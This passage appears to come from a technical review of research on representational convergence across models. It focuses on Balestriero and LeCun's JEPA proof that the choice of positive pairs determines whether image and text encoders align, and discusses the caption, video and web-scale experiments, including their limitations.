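None of these comparisons establishes what makes models alike, because capable models often share both training data and tasks. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, treat overlap in each as a possible cause. To vary the task without changing the inputs, they use different labels for the same data. Because they define tasks within one learning paradigm, such as supervised learning, this design can test the proposed effect of task generality, but not whether a classifier and a contrastive model converge.

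Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, froze DINOv2, SigLIP, MAE and ResNet encoders, which had been trained with different objectives, and trained a transformer on the features of each. Every transformer had the same architecture and learned to predict its encoder's features for the next frame of a simulated scene from the previous frames and actions.

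Over ten passes through the data, the transformers trained on SigLIP and MAE features became more similar to a reference transformer trained on DINOv2 features in most of the five environments. The encoders were already somewhat alike, but this does not fully explain the result. After one pass, the transformers were usually less similar to the reference than their encoders were to DINOv2, but similarity often rose again with further training. Part of the rise may therefore be a recovery from the initial drop, and similarity did not keep rising steadily in longer runs.

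The transformer trained on ResNet features stayed dissimilar to the reference, and the idea that only capable models converge doesn't fully explain why. Although it was worse at planning in most environments, it succeeded 76% of the time in a maze task. The transformers trained on larger DINOv2 encoders succeeded 72 to 74% of the time and were much more similar to the reference. Comparable performance on a shared task was therefore not enough to produce similar representations. The models that became more alike were learning the same kind of prediction in the same environment, so the experiment supports convergence under a shared objective but doesn't show that models converge whatever their objective.

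## Why the choice of positive pairs may decide convergence

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proposed a condition under which image and text models must converge if they are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The positive pairs that train each model have to link the same situations in the world. They present this result as a proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues had supported with measurements and an idealised argument about contrastive learning.

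An earlier proof by Ziyin and Chuang, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, relies on the optimiser instead. They show that stochastic gradient descent leads two deep linear networks to the same representation up to a rotation, although most solutions that minimise the loss do not give matching representations. Balestriero and LeCun's argument covers nonlinear networks but assumes training reaches the best solution.

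### One problem in two coordinate systems

The proof starts from a world with a finite number of states. Each kind of data $m$, such as images or text, turns a state $z$ into an input $g_m(z)$, and no two states give the same input. Training draws related pairs of states $(z, z')$ from a distribution $\pi$ and minimises

$$L_m(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\ell\big(f(g_m(z)),\, f(g_m(z'))\big) + \Omega(f).$$

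Here $\ell$ measures how much the outputs for a pair disagree, and $\Omega$ prevents collapse and depends only on the distribution of the outputs. The proof has three steps:

1. The encoder $f$ and the rendering $g_m$ affect the loss only in combination, as a function $h(z) = f(g_m(z))$ that gives each state a vector.
2. Because $g_m$ loses nothing, a flexible enough encoder can produce any $h$. If images and text share the same $\pi$, training on either is a search for the same $h$.
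3. If the best $h$ is unique up to a rotation, both encoders find it. One rotation then turns the image encoder's output for every state into the text encoder's output.

Uniqueness holds for a JEPA with $k$ uncorrelated output dimensions of variance 1, provided the positive-pair graph has a gap after its $k$-th eigenvalue. Balestriero and LeCun ran their experiments with LeJEPA, for which they assume uniqueness without proving it.

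Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports a related theorem from May 2026. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved that LeJEPA recovers a world's underlying variables up to a rotation if they are Gaussian, and that no other distribution works in the class of worlds they studied. The theorem does not fill this gap because a world with finitely many states cannot be exactly Gaussian.

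### When the pairs differ

Images and captions rarely have exactly the same pairs. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the normalised matrices of their two graphs, and let $\delta$ be the gap after the $k$-th eigenvalue of one of them. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\min\left(\sqrt{k}\,\lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_2,\ \lVert K_1-K_2\rVert_F\right),$$

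where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. Representations can therefore differ more when the graphs differ more or when the gap is small.

In the earlier graph of sitting and lying cats and dogs, class had an eigenvalue of 0.8 and pose 0.2. Suppose the positive pairs for the images' captions differ slightly, giving class 0.7 and pose 0.3. For one-dimensional representations, the bound on the distance between the image and text networks' representations is $2.83 \times 0.1/0.6 \approx 0.47$, while unrelated representations would be 1.41 apart. The true distance is zero, because both networks keep class. If the caption pairs instead gave pose the larger eigenvalue, the text network would keep pose while the image network kept class, and no rotation could align them.

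### Two observations or two corruptions

A scene can have many photographs and many descriptions. Balestriero and LeCun therefore add a *nuisance*, meaning whatever varies between observations of the same scene, such as a photograph's viewpoint or a caption's wording. It is a nuisance only for alignment, since a robot that acts through a camera must track the camera's viewpoint.

They call a positive pair a *good view* if it is two observations of one scene, such as captions written by two people. A *bad view* is two corruptions of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two maskings of a caption, so the pair shares that observation's incidental details (its nuisance) as well as the scene.

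In this example, a text network has two dimensions, and the captions vary in animal, pose and wording. The table gives made-up correlations between the two members of a positive pair.

| Feature | Two maskings of one caption | Two people's captions, both masked |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 0.7 | 0 |
| Pose | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The network keeps the features that correlate most strongly between the two members of a positive pair. When it trains on two masked versions of the same caption, it keeps the animal and the wording but loses the pose. Pairing captions written by two people makes it keep both the animal and the pose. A network trained on crops of photographs could similarly lose the pose and keep the viewpoint.

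No rotation can match wording to anything in a photograph. Each dimension that a network uses to encode its nuisance adds at least 2 to the average squared distance between the two representations. That distance is 4 for unrelated two-dimensional representations, so half of the possible alignment is lost in the example.

### Next-token prediction as a kind of pairing

For a context $c$ with representation $h(c)$, and a next token $y$ with output vector $w_y$, the usual loss of a causal language model is

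$$-\,h(c)\cdot w_y + \log\sum_v e^{h(c)\cdot w_v}.$$

The first term of the next-token prediction loss rewards agreement between the context and its next token, and the second prevents collapse. The loss therefore has the form of a JEPA whose positive pairs are the beginning of a text and its continuation. Both come from the same document, so they share its author's wording and style, just as two masked versions of the same caption do.

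Next-token prediction also links different texts indirectly, because contexts with the same next token tend to get similar vectors. But one shared token carries little information about a scene. Connecting all the descriptions of a scene therefore takes long chains of these links, and common words like "the" also connect unrelated scenes. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models need so much text to align with vision. They describe it as a prediction to test, because their theorem on nuisance assumes a single encoder, whereas next-token prediction uses one for contexts and another for tokens.

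### Tests with captions and video

Balestriero and LeCun trained small text encoders of equal size on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, each described by five people. None of the encoders received images. The table gives the fraction of ten nearest neighbours that each encoder shared with a separately trained image JEPA and with DINOv2, where chance is 0.01. The last column estimates how much of the text representation depends on the scene rather than on the particular caption, with a maximum of 1.

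| Training | Image JEPA | DINOv2 | Explained by scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one image | 0.062 | 0.232 | 0.80 |
| JEPA, parts of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.66 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.042 | 0.122 | 0.61 |
| Next-token prediction, two captions in a row | 0.043 | 0.132 | not reported |

Pairing different captions nearly doubled the overlap with DINOv2, and the last column fits the proposed explanation. But next-token prediction hardly benefited from having two descriptions of the same scene (bottom row), so the loss also has to treat the descriptions as equivalent.

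Captioned video provides several observations of the same scene in both images and text. With 7,000 captioned clips, the overlap between image and text encoders was 0.039 when both trained on corruptions. It rose to 0.043 when the image encoder trained on different frames of a clip, to 0.059 when the text encoder trained on different captions, and to 0.067 when both changes were made. This is the closest test of the theorem, though the gain from using different frames was small.

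### Web text and larger language models

The larger experiments used up to 940 million web images, each with its original web text and two captions from an image-captioning model. The benchmark for overlap with DINOv2 was the set of 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions that Huh and colleagues had used. An encoder with 109 million parameters, trained to match different texts paired with the same image, reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. A model with the same architecture and source of text, trained to predict the next token, reached 0.111 after 900 million samples, about 42 times as many.

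That ratio may be too high. Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token model earlier in this run, so it might have reached the same level with fewer samples. Each JEPA sample also contained three texts, and the saving in tokens was only 14-fold. With smaller encoders and an equal 21.6 million samples, the JEPA still did better, scoring 0.108 to 0.071.

The next table compares published models with the 109-million-parameter encoders after 900 million training samples. Each column heading gives the image encoder and the set of images.

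| Text encoder | DINOv2, Wikipedia | CLIP, Wikipedia | DINOv2, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different texts of one image | 0.184 | 0.230 | 0.161 |
| JEPA, two maskings of one text | 0.088 | 0.116 | not reported |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 0.111 | 0.146 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.210 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.113 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 | 0.159 | 0.132 |

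The JEPA's Wikipedia scores are averages over three runs whose settings Balestriero and LeCun chose partly based on this benchmark. Another run, with twice the weight on LeJEPA's anti-collapse term, scored only 0.121 with DINOv2, and they then used the lower weight. The average over all four runs with DINOv2 is 0.168, still higher than the score of any language model they tested. With CLIP's image encoder, the four-run average is about level with Qwen2.5-72B (0.212 against 0.210).

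Adding more images did not make up for poorly chosen positive pairs. In smaller encoders trained on 20 million samples, increasing the collection from 0.4 million to 51 million images raised the overlap from 0.090 to 0.115 when the positive pairs were different texts for the same image. When the pairs were corrupted versions of the same text, the overlap stayed between 0.054 and 0.057.

### Where the descriptions come from

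Choosing good positive pairs of texts requires knowing which texts describe the same scene. For the web data, most of this information came from the captioning model, which uses CLIP to process images. The text encoder never received an image, but its training texts contained information from a model trained on images and captions together.

Balestriero and LeCun tested how much the generated captions mattered by replacing them with paraphrases of the web text, written by a language model that had not seen the images. With about 2 million images, the overlap fell from 0.107 to 0.060, slightly above the 0.055 from corrupting the web text alone. They acknowledge that their models' lead over large language models depends on the generated captions.

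The choice of texts also changes how much pairing helps. The following results come from a smaller encoder trained on the texts of 50 million images.

| Texts for each image | Different texts paired | Parts of one text paired |
|---|---|---|
| Web text and two generated captions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two generated captions | 0.096 | 0.092 |

Two texts about the same scene do not always make a good positive pair. With only the generated captions, pairing different texts made almost no difference on this benchmark, although it improved retrieval of Flickr captions. This may be because two captions from the same model share much of their style, which makes them more like two corrupted copies of one text than descriptions by two people.

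### From the theorem to DINOv2

DINOv2 was trained on image crops, so it is a bad-view model by Balestriero and LeCun's definition. They acknowledge that none of their experiments fully meets the theorem's conditions. They kept DINOv2 fixed so that they could compare their text encoders with the language models in earlier work. The good-view text encoder also scored highest when they used CLIP, masked autoencoders or an image JEPA instead.

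In the video experiment, DINOv2 shared more neighbours with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on different frames (0.132). This supports the idea that training on similar kinds of pairs leads to similar representations, but it also means that agreement with DINOv2 is not a neutral measure of how well a model represents the world.

Captions also violate the assumption that an input determines its state, because they omit much of what a photograph shows. Balestriero and LeCun treat this as a difference between the two graphs, which the bound covers only indirectly. Perfect alignment would require an image encoder to discard everything the captions leave out.

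Like the finite training sets discussed earlier, the positive pairs used in practice may not determine a single best solution. If every pair joins two captions of the same photograph, different scenes can be linked only by captions that fit several photographs or by limits on what the network can distinguish.

### What alignment measures

If the theorem's conditions held, the encoders would share all their nearest neighbours. On the main benchmark, the good-view encoder shared only about two in ten with DINOv2 (0.184) or CLIP (0.230). Koepke and colleagues showed that this benchmark is coarse by enlarging the collection. They also argue that scoring well above chance is not evidence of convergence, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail.

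Balestriero and LeCun also report that the good-view encoder kept its lead on 5,000 COCO images, though this collection is still far smaller than the millions that Koepke and colleagues used. The encoder also led on CKA, with 0.507 against 0.418 for Qwen2.5-72B. Gröger and colleagues found that width and depth can inflate CKA, but this would more likely favour the much larger language model.

A harder test is to find the rotation without any matched images and captions, using only the geometry of the two sets. On Flickr, the resulting map ranked the correct caption first among 1,000 for 16.4% of images with the good-view encoder, and for at most 0.3% with the encoders trained in other ways. But on COCO, the bad-view JEPA also aligned well, while next-token prediction failed in half of its runs. The difference between JEPAs and next-token prediction therefore mattered more on COCO than the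 choice of pairs.

The early responses included no independent replication. PyTorchKR's *플라토닉 표현 정리* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, notes that uniqueness is unproved, that the settings were chosen after seeing the benchmark, and that the captions were generated. Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM ne* (2026) presents the work as possible proof that a language model's size does not determine its quality.

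The experiments do not support that broader reading, because they measure agreement with vision models and a few related abilities, but not reasoning, factual knowledge or writing. On a test of sentence similarity, a 33-million-parameter good-view encoder had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, compared with 0.35 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, but an encoder trained on a billion sentence pairs reached 0.83. A representation that discards wording may align well with photographs, but a model needs some of that discarded information to write the next sentence.
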